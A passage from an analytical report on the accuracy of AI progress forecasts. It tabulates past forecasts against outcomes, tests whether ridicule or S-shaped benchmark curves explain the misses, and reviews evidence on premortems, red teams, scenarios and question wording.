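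| Outcome | Forecast | Expected? | Happened? | Earlier ridicule or avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% on MATH by June 2022 | Hypermind: 12.7% | No | Yes | One remark, reported afterwards |
| 67% on MMLU by June 2022 | Hypermind: 57.1% | No | Yes | None found |
| Good high-school essay by early 2023 | ESPAI 2016: 2026 | No | Yes | None found |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | XPT: 2.3% and 8.6% chance | No | Yes | None found |
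| 80% on Cybench by end of 2025 | AI Digest: 62% | No | Yes | None found |
| $30 billion AI company revenue by end of 2025 | AI Digest: $16 billion | No | Yes | None found |
| 50% on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) by end of 2025 | LEAP: 14% in 2026 | No | Yes | None found |
| 90% on FrontierMath by September 2026 | LEAP: 55% by end of 2027 | No | Yes | Doubts only |
| Famous open mathematics problem solved by end of 2026 | ESPAI 2024: about 2054 | No | Yes | "Pure fantasy" |
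| Millennium Prize Problem solved in 2025 | ESPAI 2024: about 2054 | No | No | The same remark |
| AI smarter than any human by end of 2025 | ESPAI 2023: 10% chance by 2027 | No | No | Open dispute only |
| Half of white-collar jobs replaced in 2025 | LEAP: AI assists with 4% of work | No | No | None found |
| Simple Python code by end of 2024 | ESPAI 2016: 2024 | Yes | Yes | None found |
| 1.1 on RE-Bench by end of 2025 | AI Digest: 1.1 | Yes | Yes | None found |
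| 40% on FrontierMath by end of 2025 | AI Digest: 40% | Yes | Yes | None found |
| Laundry folding at shop speed by 2022 | ESPAI 2016: 2022 | Yes | No | None found |
| AI better than radiologists by 2021 | Hinton: "completely obvious" | Yes | No | None found |
| Ford's driverless ride-hailing by 2021 | Ford: 2021 | Yes | No | None found |
| 88% on SWE-bench Verified by end of 2025 | AI Digest: 88% | Yes | No | None found |
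| 2% of Americans naming technology as top problem in 2025 | AI Digest: 2% | Yes | No | None found |

The four cases come out as follows.

| | Happened | Did not happen |
|---|---|---|
| **Not expected** | 9 (1 ridiculed) | 3 (1 ridiculed) |
| **Expected** | 3 | 5 |

The table doesn't show that three-quarters of unlikely outcomes come true. It includes "67% on MMLU" because a model scored 67.5%. Forecasters also correctly thought a score of 80% very unlikely by that date, but nobody lists all the scores that AI didn't reach.

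Comparing the ridiculed outcomes with the other unexpected ones is more useful, but only two of the twelve were ridiculed. One of those two happened, as did eight of the other ten. A more generous coder could drop the 2025 Millennium row as a duplicate and count the MATH and FrontierMath rows as ridiculed. Then all three ridiculed outcomes would have happened, along with six of the other eight. But there is a 51% chance that three outcomes picked at random from those eleven would all have happened, so even this coding provides almost no evidence that ridicule made a difference.

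### How good is the evidence of ridicule?

Both ridiculed outcomes are classed that way because of a single remark, in which Gary Marcus called Eric Schmidt's mathematics forecast "pure fantasy". Todd dates the forecast to July 2025 but gives no date for Marcus's reply. The reply presumably came before AI started solving famous problems, since it would have made little sense afterwards.

An OpenAI employee gave a 60% chance of AI solving a Millennium problem in 2025. Anyone who called that fantasy was right about the deadline, but AI settled the Jacobian conjecture, open since 1939, the following July. Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, reports that others had verified the result by the next morning. Navier–Stokes, which is a Millennium problem, followed in September.

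Another failed prediction nearly came true a year late. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes a social media user who expected a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge in many subjects, by the end of 2025. The best score at the time of the review was 37.2%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports a score of 74.2% with tools.

Most of the scepticism on record was ordinary public argument, in which people can be quite wrong but aren't avoiding the subject. In March 2025, *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025) reported a dispute over whether superhuman AI was really "coming into view". That October, Fortune (2025) reported that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy found AI agents promising but far from reliable, while the head of the chipmaker Nvidia was calling 2025 "the year of AI agents". Karpathy also called the underlying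 models "amazing".

Murphy and colleagues quote a harsher comment from one of the low forecasters on the LEAP panel, a mathematician who doubted that language models could ever excel at complex mathematics and called them "linguistic pattern-replication machines". The phrase is contemptuous, but the mathematician also gave a reason for the doubt, arguing that advanced mathematics needs conceptual creativity that doesn't come from patterns in language.

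Human-level AI, the subject with the best evidence of ridicule, is missing from the table. Müller and Bostrom reported that some people in the early 2010s considered it science fiction, but nobody can yet say whether the predictions about it were right. Marcus has long argued that simply making models bigger was unlikely to produce AGI, and in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025) he declared that this approach had failed, after about half a trillion dollars of investment. That argument isn't settled either.

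"None found" is also weak evidence that nobody ridiculed a prediction, because people may have laughed at it in conversation or a referee may have rejected a paper in private. The tally can show only that surprises happened without documented ridicule.

### Surprises on respectable subjects

Predicting higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, carried little social risk. Hypermind's forecasters still greatly underestimated the scores in 2022 and again in 2023.

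The social explanation probably doesn't account for the revenue forecasts, even if any number far above the trend can make a forecaster look gullible, whatever the subject. Many of AI Digest's respondents had already predicted machines that outperform humans by 2030 and a real risk of human extinction, so they would probably have been willing to forecast $30 billion if they had expected it.

Respondents were also more overconfident about revenue than about anything else in the survey. Some gave ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Epoch AI found that the revenue ranges contained it only 58% of the time, compared with 70% for Cybench, 77% for FrontierMath and 87% for SWE-bench Verified. Revenue is an ordinary thing to forecast, so it should have been one of the easier questions if embarrassment about strange ideas were the main problem.

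Public doubt about the AI business doesn't explain these forecasts. Fortune (2025) reported concerns that the share prices of companies such as Nvidia had "become detached from their earnings", but that was in August 2025, seven months after AI Digest's survey closed. Share prices can also be too high even when revenue is growing quickly.

The five expected outcomes that didn't happen also fit poorly with the social explanation, because researchers evidently accepted some dramatic forecasts readily and were wrong about those too. When Hinton made his bold prediction about radiologists, for example, the other leading researchers on stage didn't object.

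### How S-shaped progress misleads forecasters

The main rival explanation is that forecasters misjudged how benchmark scores rise over time. Most benchmarks have a few easy problems, a few very hard ones and many in between. If AI systems improve at a steady rate, their scores follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, quickly through the middle and slowly again near the top.

A gain of one percentage point therefore represents more progress near the bottom or top of the curve than in the middle. To correct for this, statisticians use log-odds. For a score *p*, written as a fraction, the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*).

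| Change in score | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 2 | 0.71 |
| 10% to 20% | 10 | 0.81 |
| 10% to 12% | 2 | 0.20 |

On a log-odds scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is nearly as large as a rise from 10% to 20%, and over three times as large as a rise from 10% to 12%.

Suppose a benchmark score starts at 2% and its odds triple every six months. A forecaster who thinks in percentage points assumes each six-month gain will equal the last.

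| Months since start | Actual score | Forecast made six months before |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | |
| 6 | 5.8% | |
| 12 | 15.5% | 9.5% |
| 18 | 35.5% | 25.3% |
| 24 | 62.3% | 55.5% |
| 30 | 83.2% | 89.1% |
| 36 | 93.7% | 104.1% |

The forecasts are too low in the first half of the curve and too high in the second half, and the last forecast is impossible. Longer-range forecasts are much less accurate. After six months, this forecaster would predict a score of about 25% for month 36, but the actual score is 94%.

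Todd's own FrontierMath forecast shows the problem. The LEAP questionnaire gave a starting score of 19%, and he predicted 32% by the end of 2026. That is a log-odds gain of 0.70, about the same as a rise from 2% to 4%. He says he had corrected this mistake by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards.

The curve may also help explain why the SWE-bench Verified forecast was too high. The best score was already between 55% and 72% while people were answering, so further points were about to become harder to gain. Some respondents considered the S-shape but expected the steep part to last until scores were near the ceiling.

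Thinking in percentage points explains only part of the LEAP forecast, because the experts as a group also expected a real slowdown. The median expert forecast FrontierMath scores of 31% by the end of 2025, 55% by the end of 2027 and 75% by the end of 2030. In log-odds, that is a gain of about 0.9 a year at first, then 0.5, then 0.3. Continuing at the pace they expected for 2025 would have given about 74% for 2027 and 98% for 2030.

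One forecaster who gave a low estimate wrote that the fastest progress was over and that AI was approaching the flat end of the S-curve. Scores were at 19%, so this could be true only if they were going to level off far below 100%. Another panellist used the same curve to argue that gains would get bigger as scores approached 50%.

Extrapolating in log-odds isn't reliable either. According to Murphy and colleagues, the best FrontierMath score rose from 1.03% in June 2024 to 19% in April 2025. At that pace in log-odds, it would have reached about 75% by the end of the year. The actual score was 40.7%, much closer to the median expert's forecast of 31%.

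Log-odds are very sensitive near zero, which is part of the problem. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes a private set of 290 problems in the main benchmark, so a score of 1.03% on that set means three correct answers. With two correct answers, the starting point would have been 0.4 lower in log-odds, and the trend would have looked even steeper.

The MATH surprise in 2022 was too large for the curve to explain. Hypermind's central forecast implied a log-odds gain of 0.67 over the previous year's best score, but the actual gain was 2.61. To predict the actual score, forecasters would have had to expect almost four times as much progress in log-odds, or more than seven times as much in percentage points.

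### One benchmark, several communities

If social norms held forecasts down, people in a community where expecting fast progress was normal should have done better. At first glance, the forecasts for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 support this. AI Digest's respondents predicted 40%, almost exactly the 40.7% that AI achieved, while LEAP's experts predicted 31% even though they answered months later.

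But AI Digest's 40% combines forecasts from people who answered before and after OpenAI announced o3's score of 24%. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast was about 30 points too low before the announcement and about 10 points too high afterwards.

| Group | Best score known or shown | Median forecast for end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Digest, before o3 | 2% | About 10% |
| AI Digest, after o3 | 24% | About 50% |
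| LEAP experts | 19% | 31% |
| LEAP public | 19% | 27% |
| Result | | 40.7% |

The AI Digest community's forecasts rose by about 40 points in a few weeks, and its norms can't have changed much in that time. Expecting fast progress in general didn't help people foresee o3.

The two surveys also gave people different starting scores. The 24% came from OpenAI's own test, and Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) marked it as unconfirmed in *AI 2025 Forecasts* because they didn't know whether the run had exceeded their cost limit. In Epoch AI's tests, o3's best score was only 18.7%. LEAP used a score from Epoch AI's tests, and its question didn't mention a cost limit.

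The problems may also have differed slightly. Epoch AI's set of 290 is dated 28 February 2025, after AI Digest's survey had closed. LEAP asked about the benchmark as it stood in April, without the harder Tier 4 problems. The questions are similar enough for a rough comparison, but a nine-point gap between the medians is weak evidence about social norms.

The forecasts still differ after allowing for the starting scores. AI Digest's later respondents expected a gain of about 26 points in a year, while LEAP's experts expected 12 points in eight and a half months, or about 17 a year. Norms could explain the gap, but people who already believed in fast progress were also more likely to sign up for AI Digest's survey. The LEAP forecast also wasn't a bad miss, since the median expert gave a 25% chance of a score above 41.3%, which put the result just inside the range they considered reasonably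 likely.

Forecasters who assumed fast progress sometimes overshot by more than LEAP's experts undershot. *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024), a Metaculus question from the people behind the AI Digest survey, at one point had a median forecast of 65.7% from 15 forecasters. The latest estimate was 42.4%, from 22 forecasters. Epoch AI's reviewer had expected a score clearly above 50% and thought 75% was reasonable. He now thinks he updated too much on o3, and that he relied too much on the benchmark's difficulty levels, because models can sometimes guess the answer to a hard problem from an informal argument.

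Even within AI Digest's survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 did no better on the benchmarks than the rest.

The comparison for 2026 is less certain, because the 94% score is from Epoch AI's corrected version of the benchmark. Under LEAP's rules, if the problems change, the organisers will try to have models tested on the original April 2025 version, so the official result for its 2027 question could be lower.

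### Which explanation fits best?

| Explanation | Surprises it fits | Surprises it fits poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of ridicule | Famous mathematics problems | MMLU, Cybench, revenue |
| Thinking in percentage points | FrontierMath in 2026, perhaps LiveCodeBench Pro | MATH, revenue |
| Unexpected new methods | MATH, o3's FrontierMath score | Revenue |
| Outdated or secret information | Revenue, Cybench, Navier–Stokes | School essays |

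No single explanation covers all the surprises. Outdated or secret information is the best-supported one, because its effect can be estimated in two cases. An old starting figure accounts for about half the error in both the Cybench and revenue forecasts. But respondents also underestimated how fast revenue would grow. Many of those who gave reasons assumed it would double or triple in a year, and even tripling from the correct starting figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

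Forecasters also make a social judgement when they decide whom to believe, even when nobody is being ridiculed. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, took seriously Demis Hassabis's claim that DeepMind was close to solving a Millennium problem. In the Forecasting Research Institute's interview, he describes a forecaster in this position as "a bullshit filter". He gave a 40% chance of AI solving or helping to solve one of the problems by 2030, about twice the median for experts and for other superforecasters. He had expected them to give the DeepMind claim more weight, though he thought some might never have seen it.

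If many forecasters discounted the claim because company leaders often exaggerate, the community's forecasts could be too low even if no one felt embarrassed about the outcome itself.

### What would have settled the question?

The claim that surprises clustered around ridiculed outcomes would have been refuted if those outcomes had come true no more often than others with similar forecasts, for example 15% of the time in both groups. Rates of 15% for ridiculed outcomes and 5% for the others would have supported it.

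Twenty outcomes are too few to distinguish between these patterns. A reviewer would need about 140 outcomes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 15% and 5% at the usual level of statistical significance, and more if the outcomes were correlated. The outcomes here are correlated. Four of the nine surprises concern mathematics, so one advance in mathematical reasoning could have produced several of them.

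The tally does count against the stronger claim that most surprises were outcomes people had mocked. Only one of the nine surprises has documented ridicule, and the claim would require at least five.

Choosing the outcomes after the fact also makes forecasters look worse than they were. The 2016 ESPAI survey fixed its 32 milestones in advance, and Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged its forecasts "just right" overall, even though the media had called ChatGPT "shocking". The direction of the errors has varied too. Open Philanthropy cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 Metaculus questions about AI, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. Those results show little sign of a taboo against bold AI forecasts at the time.

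## Do premortems, red teams and written scenarios reduce misses?

No published trial seems to have tested whether premortems, red teams or written scenarios make people's forecasts about AI more accurate. Researchers have mostly tested premortems on plans, where the exercise lowers people's confidence and often helps them identify more risks. Forecasters who become less confident will be badly surprised less often, but they will also assign more probability to events that never happen.

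### How a premortem works

In a premortem, people assume that their plan has already failed and explain why. Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, sets out the usual steps:

1. The team hears the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. For a few minutes, everyone separately writes down every reason they can think of, especially ones they would normally be too polite to mention.
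4. Each person reads out one reason, starting with the project manager, and they continue until the group has recorded them all.
5. The project manager goes through the list and looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

Klein designed the premortem for teams whose members are reluctant to voice doubts. In one session on software for planning military air campaigns, a man who had said nothing at the long kickoff meeting pointed out that one algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a much faster shortcut, which they had been reluctant to mention.

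AI researchers gave low forecasts in private as well as in public, so a premortem would probably have revealed few hidden expectations of fast progress. To help, it would have had to make researchers look for possibilities they hadn't considered.

A forecast can also fail in two directions, unlike a project. Forecasters who only imagine AI moving faster than they expected will find reasons to raise their numbers, whether or not the numbers were too low. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) includes a two-sided premortem as an instruction for AI models. The model is first told to suppose that the consensus forecast was much too high, and to identify the false assumption and the evidence people ignored. It is then told to suppose that the consensus was much too low.

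### Where the 30% figure comes from

In a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, people gave about 30% more reasons for an event when they imagined that it had certainly happened than when they imagined that it might. As Collins points out in *The premortem*, the researchers didn't assess how good the reasons were, so the extra ones may have been bad. Klein cited the study when he wrote that imagining an event has already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%", and articles about premortems often mention a 30% improvement.

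Another much-cited study, by Beth Veinott, Gary Klein and Sterling Wiggins in 2010, measured people's confidence in a plan. According to Collins, 178 university students assessed a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu outbreak, each using one of five methods. The premortem lowered confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or only cons. After the students thought of solutions, confidence recovered more in the premortem group than in the others. Nobody carried out the plan, so we can't tell which level of confidence was right.

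A smaller trial had a similar result. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, gave 53 students a plan for responding to a security breach at their university. Those who imagined that the plan had failed lost more confidence than those who imagined success or did an unrelated task. In a second experiment with 43 students, doing the premortem in a group rather than alone made no significant difference.

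Two other studies come closer to measuring performance. In 2016 Dennis Gallop and colleagues gave 101 experienced managers and engineers a scenario from a real project to add a new type of fuse to a torpedo. Teams of four to six had 45 minutes to identify risks, using either a premortem or ordinary brainstorming. Collins reports that a panel of senior academics, who didn't know which method each team had used, judged that the premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible. They were also better at spotting the rare, serious problems that the people running the real project had missed.

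This experiment is the best evidence that a premortem can help people foresee a surprise. But the teams only had to name the risks. A forecaster also has to judge whether a newly noticed risk has a 1% or a 30% chance of happening, and the experiment didn't test that skill.

The other study is *Improving Planning*, a master's thesis from Michigan Technological University. In its first experiment, 52 army cadets worked in teams on six timed field exercises, using a premortem for three and the standard military method for the other three. They committed fewer fouls with the premortem and took no longer. The thesis also compared premortems with asking people to imagine the worst case. In one experiment, there was no significant difference in how many reasons or solutions people produced. In another, people produced more reasons with the premortem. Part of the benefit may therefore come from thinking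 about failure at all, rather than from pretending that it has already happened.

### Premortems on real predictions

Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2021), in *Problems with Premortems*, tried premortems on people making predictions for money. In the two largest of their four studies, 937 people predicted the results of basketball playoffs and 708 made fantasy football predictions. Afterward, some imagined that they had done badly and gave at least two reasons. Others imagined that they had done well, or imagined their results without being told whether they were good or bad.

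The premortem lowered confidence, especially compared with imagining success. But people tended to blame their imagined failures on things outside their control, such as bad luck, rather than on their own skill or effort. When participants could then do more research or change their predictions, the premortem group was no more likely to do so. The published summary gives no accuracy results, but a premortem is unlikely to make predictions much more accurate if people don't act on it.

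AI forecasters could easily make the same excuses. A forecaster who imagines a miss and writes "there was an unexpected breakthrough" has learned almost nothing. It would be far more useful to write "I assumed that scores would rise by the same number of points each year", because the forecaster can check that assumption immediately.

One trial did measure accuracy, but the forecasters were AI models. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) asked four models from 2024 to forecast 100 yes-or-no questions about subjects such as elections, economics and the weather. They compared a plain request for a probability with 37 versions that added an instruction. The table shows how some of these instructions changed the average Brier score, which was about 0.22 overall. A minus sign means greater accuracy.

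| Added instruction | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Start from how often similar events happened | −0.011 |
| Do a premortem | −0.008 |
| Imagine different scenarios | −0.007 |
| Criticise your own answer | −0.004 |
| Simulate a debate | −0.003 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 |

Of these six, only Bayesian reasoning, a formal way of updating probabilities on new evidence, had a statistically significant effect in the main analysis, and it made the forecasts worse. The uncertainty range for the premortem's effect runs from an improvement of about 0.019 to a worsening of about 0.003, so a modest benefit remains possible. A simpler analysis put the premortem's improvement at 0.013, but this was no longer significant after correcting for the number of instructions tested. In a second study, a combination of the premortem and scenario instructions did slightly worse than the plain request.

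The premortem made the models' forecasts slightly bolder. They were on average 15.4 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 13.4 points for the plain request. People in the other trials became less confident after a premortem, so the results for AI models are a poor guide to how one would affect human forecasters. Newer models might also respond differently.

### Dan Mayland's forecast

The superforecaster Dan Mayland used a premortem when he answered LEAP's question about the Millennium Prize Problems, and he describes his reasoning in an interview with the Forecasting Research Institute.

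He first specified that AI would count as having "substantially assisted" if a panel of five specialist mathematicians would agree that its contribution was original, important and unlikely to have come about without AI. He gave only a 2% chance for 2027 because of the Clay Institute's waiting period.

For the later dates, he first considered how quickly people solve such problems. He counted from when the problems first arose, about a century ago on average, rather than from 2000, when the institute listed them. One solution over that longer period suggested even slower progress. He was unsure how much AI's benchmark scores mattered. Demis Hassabis's statement about DeepMind influenced his forecast most.

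Then he imagined being wrong in each direction. He might have underestimated AI by assuming that whatever is hard for people must be hard for machines, overlooking Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks hard for people are often easy for computers, and vice versa. Or he might have believed too much of the hype, and larger models and new designs might have disappointed. He thought underestimation was the more likely error, partly because DeepMind was already using AI on the problem and the AI was "not going to get worse". He settled on 40% for 2030, about twice the panel's median, and 80% for 2040.

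AI solved one of the problems in September 2026, so Mayland's higher number looks good, but the official question is still open. If by the end of 2030 the institute recognises a solution produced with enough help from AI, he will get a Brier score of 0.36, against 0.64 for someone who said 20%. If it doesn't, he will get 0.16 and the other forecaster 0.04.

Even if he wins, we won't know whether the premortem helped, because the interview doesn't give his forecast from before it. He says the Hassabis statement mattered most. Other panellists may have done premortems too and still answered 20%. He is a co-author of LEAP's research, so he isn't a typical panellist.

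In the same interview, he also used a premortem for his forecast on self-driving cars. He imagined that he had been too low because regulators were relaxed and Elon Musk had suddenly turned a large number of existing cars into robotaxis, and too high because an accident had led to a backlash and a year without growth. His forecast for 2027 ended up at less than a third of the expert median, although he had been much bolder than the panel on the other question. His knowledge of each subject probably explains more of this difference than the premortem does.

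A proper test of premortems would be fairly simple. Organisers could collect forecasts from a few hundred people, then ask a random half to do a premortem and the other half to spend the same time rereading their reasoning. Everyone would then revise their forecasts, and once the questions resolved, organisers could see which half had improved more.

### Red teams and devil's advocates

In a premortem, forecasters criticise their own forecast, whereas a red team is a separate group that criticises it for them. The forecasters might write down their probability and reasons, and the red team, using the same evidence, would make the strongest case that the number is wrong. The forecasters would then either revise it or explain why they won't. A devil's advocate does a similar job from inside the forecasting group.

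Experts have considered red-teaming a promising way to forecast AI since at least 2020. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) asked a panel to rate forecasting methods from 1 to 5. Red-team exercises scored 3.80 for importance, compared with 2.99 for forecasting tournaments, and 4.4 for feasibility. At most twelve people gave ratings, and they judged how promising the methods were rather than how well they had worked. The paper calls red-teaming "underexplored" for AI forecasting, and it still seems to be, since no controlled study appears to have tested red teams or devil's advocates on AI forecasts.

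The controlled studies from other fields mostly concern decisions rather than forecasts. In 1986 David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan had groups of business students work on a case study. Judges rated the recommendations higher when groups used a devil's advocate than when they aimed for consensus, although the consensus groups were happier with their decisions. This suggests that organised disagreement can improve a group's reasoning, but the judges did not check predictions.

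A devil's advocate may also be less useful than a person who really disagrees. In experiments published in 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that sincere dissenters stimulated more original thinking than people assigned to disagree. An assigned devil's advocate could even lead people to think of more arguments for their original view.

For AI forecasts, this would favour recruiting critics who actually expect much faster or slower progress. But sincere critics also make errors. A panel that adopted the benchmark forecasts of AI Digest's most bullish respondents would have gained nothing, although it might have learned something from their reasons.

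### Considering the opposite

Forecasters can also criticize their own answers, a technique psychologists call "considering the opposite". Before settling on an answer, they list reasons it might be wrong, or ask whether they would have judged the evidence differently if it had supported the opposite answer.

Some early experiments had encouraging results. In 1980 Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff asked people general-knowledge questions and how sure they were of their answers. Writing down reasons against the chosen answer brought people's confidence closer to their accuracy, while writing down reasons for it made little difference. In 1984 Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave people with strong views on the death penalty some research to evaluate. Telling them to be fair didn't stop them from favouring research that supported their side. They showed less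 of this bias when told to ask themselves whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had found the opposite.

The 1980 experiment is especially relevant because it measured calibration, but people are often overconfident on general-knowledge questions, so almost anything that lowers their confidence will improve their calibration. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* describes two ways the technique might work. People may split the difference between the two possibilities, or they may feel less certain and move to the middle. Neither requires them to learn anything about the question. Splitting the difference helps a forecaster who is habitually too extreme, but it would make a correct 2% forecast worse.

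Considering the opposite doesn't always work, either. *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection* reports an experiment on anchoring, in which a starting number pulls later judgements towards it. Among people given a high starting number, those who considered the opposite put the chance of using the same supplier again at 68%, compared with 74% for those who didn't. Those who considered the opposite also rated the supplier lower on cost, but not significantly lower on service. The significant effects were small, and they reach the usual threshold for significance only if one assumes beforehand that the technique can't push ratings the other way.

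As with red teams, nobody seems to have tested considering the opposite on people's forecasts of AI progress.

### Writing the future as a story

Scenario writers describe, step by step, how one event might lead to the next, which can reveal contradictions in their expectations. In 2023, ESPAI respondents moved their forecast for high-level machine intelligence thirteen years earlier but hardly changed their forecasts for most individual tasks. Writing a scenario would have forced them to decide when machines would be able to do specific tasks, such as folding laundry.

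The best-known success is Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like*, published in August 2021, the same month that Hypermind opened its contest on MATH and MMLU. The scenario described entertaining but unreliable chatbots in 2022 and AI assistants becoming established by 2026, both close to what happened. It also had AI matching human experts at Diplomacy, a negotiation board game, in 2025. Meta's Cicero ranked in the top tenth of players in an online league in 2022, so that milestone arguably came early. Kokotajlo also described propaganda and censorship splitting the internet into ideological territories, which hasn't happened to the extent he described.

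Kokotajlo saw earlier than most survey respondents how important language models would become. But his scenario contains few probabilities, so nobody can give it a Brier score. It is also famous partly because it turned out well, and few people go back to grade scenarios that turned out badly.

*AI 2027*, which he and others published in April 2025, is easier to check because it contains many numbers. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), AI Futures Project compared its own predictions for 2025 with what happened.

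| Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue reaches $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A leading AI company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI, in October 2025 |
| The leading company is 3–9 months ahead | 0–2 months |

For each numerical prediction, the authors estimated how fast events had moved compared with the story. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out. In the story, the leading company reached $500 billion about two months later. OpenAI took about six months, so on this measure events moved at roughly a third of the predicted speed. The overall figure was about 65% of the predicted speed. Seven of the fifteen predictions concerned computing power, so the authors averaged by category to keep it from dominating the result. Counting each prediction equally would have given a mean of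 75% and a median of 84%.

They judged most of the descriptive predictions to be on track, but these are easier to grade generously. They acknowledge that their account of how companies train models was already true when they published it. One of their graphs also contained an error, so METR's measure of how long a software task AI can handle was moving at 66% of the speed on the graph but 104% of the speed their model implied.

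The scenario's authors used the grading to update their forecast. In the story, AI goes from fully automating programming to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of that speed, this would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so their adjusted estimate was mid-2028 to mid-2030. The scenario was useful in this case even though it was too fast, because they could compare its dated predictions with events.

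The later evidence is just as mixed. Revenue in 2026 ran well ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. But the model behind the scenario implied that by the end of that year AI would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take people about 120 hours, or three working weeks. In October, Todd thought AI was on track to reach only about six hours.

People who write scenarios can be good at ordinary forecasting. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that Kokotajlo came 41st out of 413 in the AI Digest survey, and eighth of the 138 who had answered before OpenAI announced o3's FrontierMath score. Two colleagues came 10th and 16th. However, the list includes only staff who chose to share their names, and people who understand AI well may be more likely to write scenarios.

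### Why a good story can mislead

A detailed story can seem more likely than it is. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening once the previous ones have, the whole story has only an 11% chance. Yet a reader who finds every step convincing may believe the ending.

Forecasting professionals make this mistake too. In the early 1980s, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group at a forecasting conference to estimate the chance of a break in diplomatic relations between the US and the Soviet Union. They asked another group to estimate the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break. The second group gave higher estimates, although a break following an invasion can't be more likely than a break for any reason.

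Simply imagining an outcome may lead people to overestimate its probability. *Aiding Lay Decision Making Using a Cognitive Competencies Approach* describes research in which people who first imagined an outcome later judged it more likely than people who hadn't. Philip Tetlock reports a similar effect among political experts in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. When experts worked through many detailed scenarios, they raised the probabilities of so many of them that the total exceeded 100%. The more open-minded experts, who were usually the better forecasters, were especially prone to this.

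The same effect could explain part of what premortems do. People who have just described a failure in detail may think it is more likely simply because they can picture it.

Tetlock criticised scenario analysis in his books, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that he later supported using it for AI. Collins's *Better forecasting* describes further evidence in its favour from a four-year forecasting tournament, in which forecasters received less than an hour of training a year, either in probability or in developing scenarios. Both types of training improved accuracy by around 10%. The scenario training taught people to explore their assumptions and consider best and worst cases, but it also taught them to make the probabilities of all the options add up to 100%, which guards against the inflated probabilities Tetlock had found. The questions were mostly geopolitical, so the gain might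 not be the same for AI.

### The price of false alarms

Premortems, vivid scenarios and considering the opposite can all lead people to raise very low probabilities. Whether this improves their forecasts depends on how often the unlikely outcomes happen.

Suppose a forecaster gives twenty outcomes a 2% chance each, does a premortem, and raises them all to 10%. For an outcome that happens, the Brier score falls from 0.9604 to 0.81, an improvement of 0.1504. For one that doesn't, it rises from 0.0004 to 0.01, a cost of 0.0096. If a share *q* of the outcomes happens, the change pays off when:

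0.1504*q* > 0.0096(1 − *q*)

This is true when *q* is above 6%, which is halfway between the two forecasts. Since 6% of twenty outcomes is 1.2, at least two must happen.

| Outcomes that happen | Total Brier score at 2% each | Total Brier score at 10% each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.93 | 1.80 |
| 3 | 2.89 | 2.60 |

With the logarithmic score, the threshold is about 5%, and the two sets of forecasts score almost the same if exactly one outcome happens.

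A forecaster who raised every forecast to 10% would also eliminate all twenty potential misses under the 10% rule, without learning anything about AI. A trial that only counted misses could therefore make a useless technique look excellent, so it would also need to score the forecasts for outcomes that didn't happen.

A technique is more valuable if it helps people choose which forecasts to raise. Suppose one of the twenty outcomes happens, and a premortem leads the forecaster to raise only five forecasts. If the right one is among them, the total Brier score falls from 0.97 to 0.86. If it isn't, the total rises to 1.02. The forecaster could raise as many as sixteen forecasts, including the right one, and still score slightly better than by raising none.

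## Do better questions, groups and averaging reduce misses?

Rewording a question can move people's forecasts by decades, or by a factor of hundreds of thousands, but nobody has shown which wordings make AI forecasts more accurate. A group's median forecast is usually more accurate than a single member's. Taking the median doesn't help when most of the group makes the same mistake, as happened in several of the largest AI misses.

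### Percentages and odds

For its 2023 report on the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute also surveyed 912 college graduates about the chance of human extinction by 2100. It first asked for a percentage. In a follow-up, it showed people from the same sample ten example probabilities, such as the 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X".

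| Median forecast for 2100 | As a percentage | As "1 in X" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000-fold |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000-fold |

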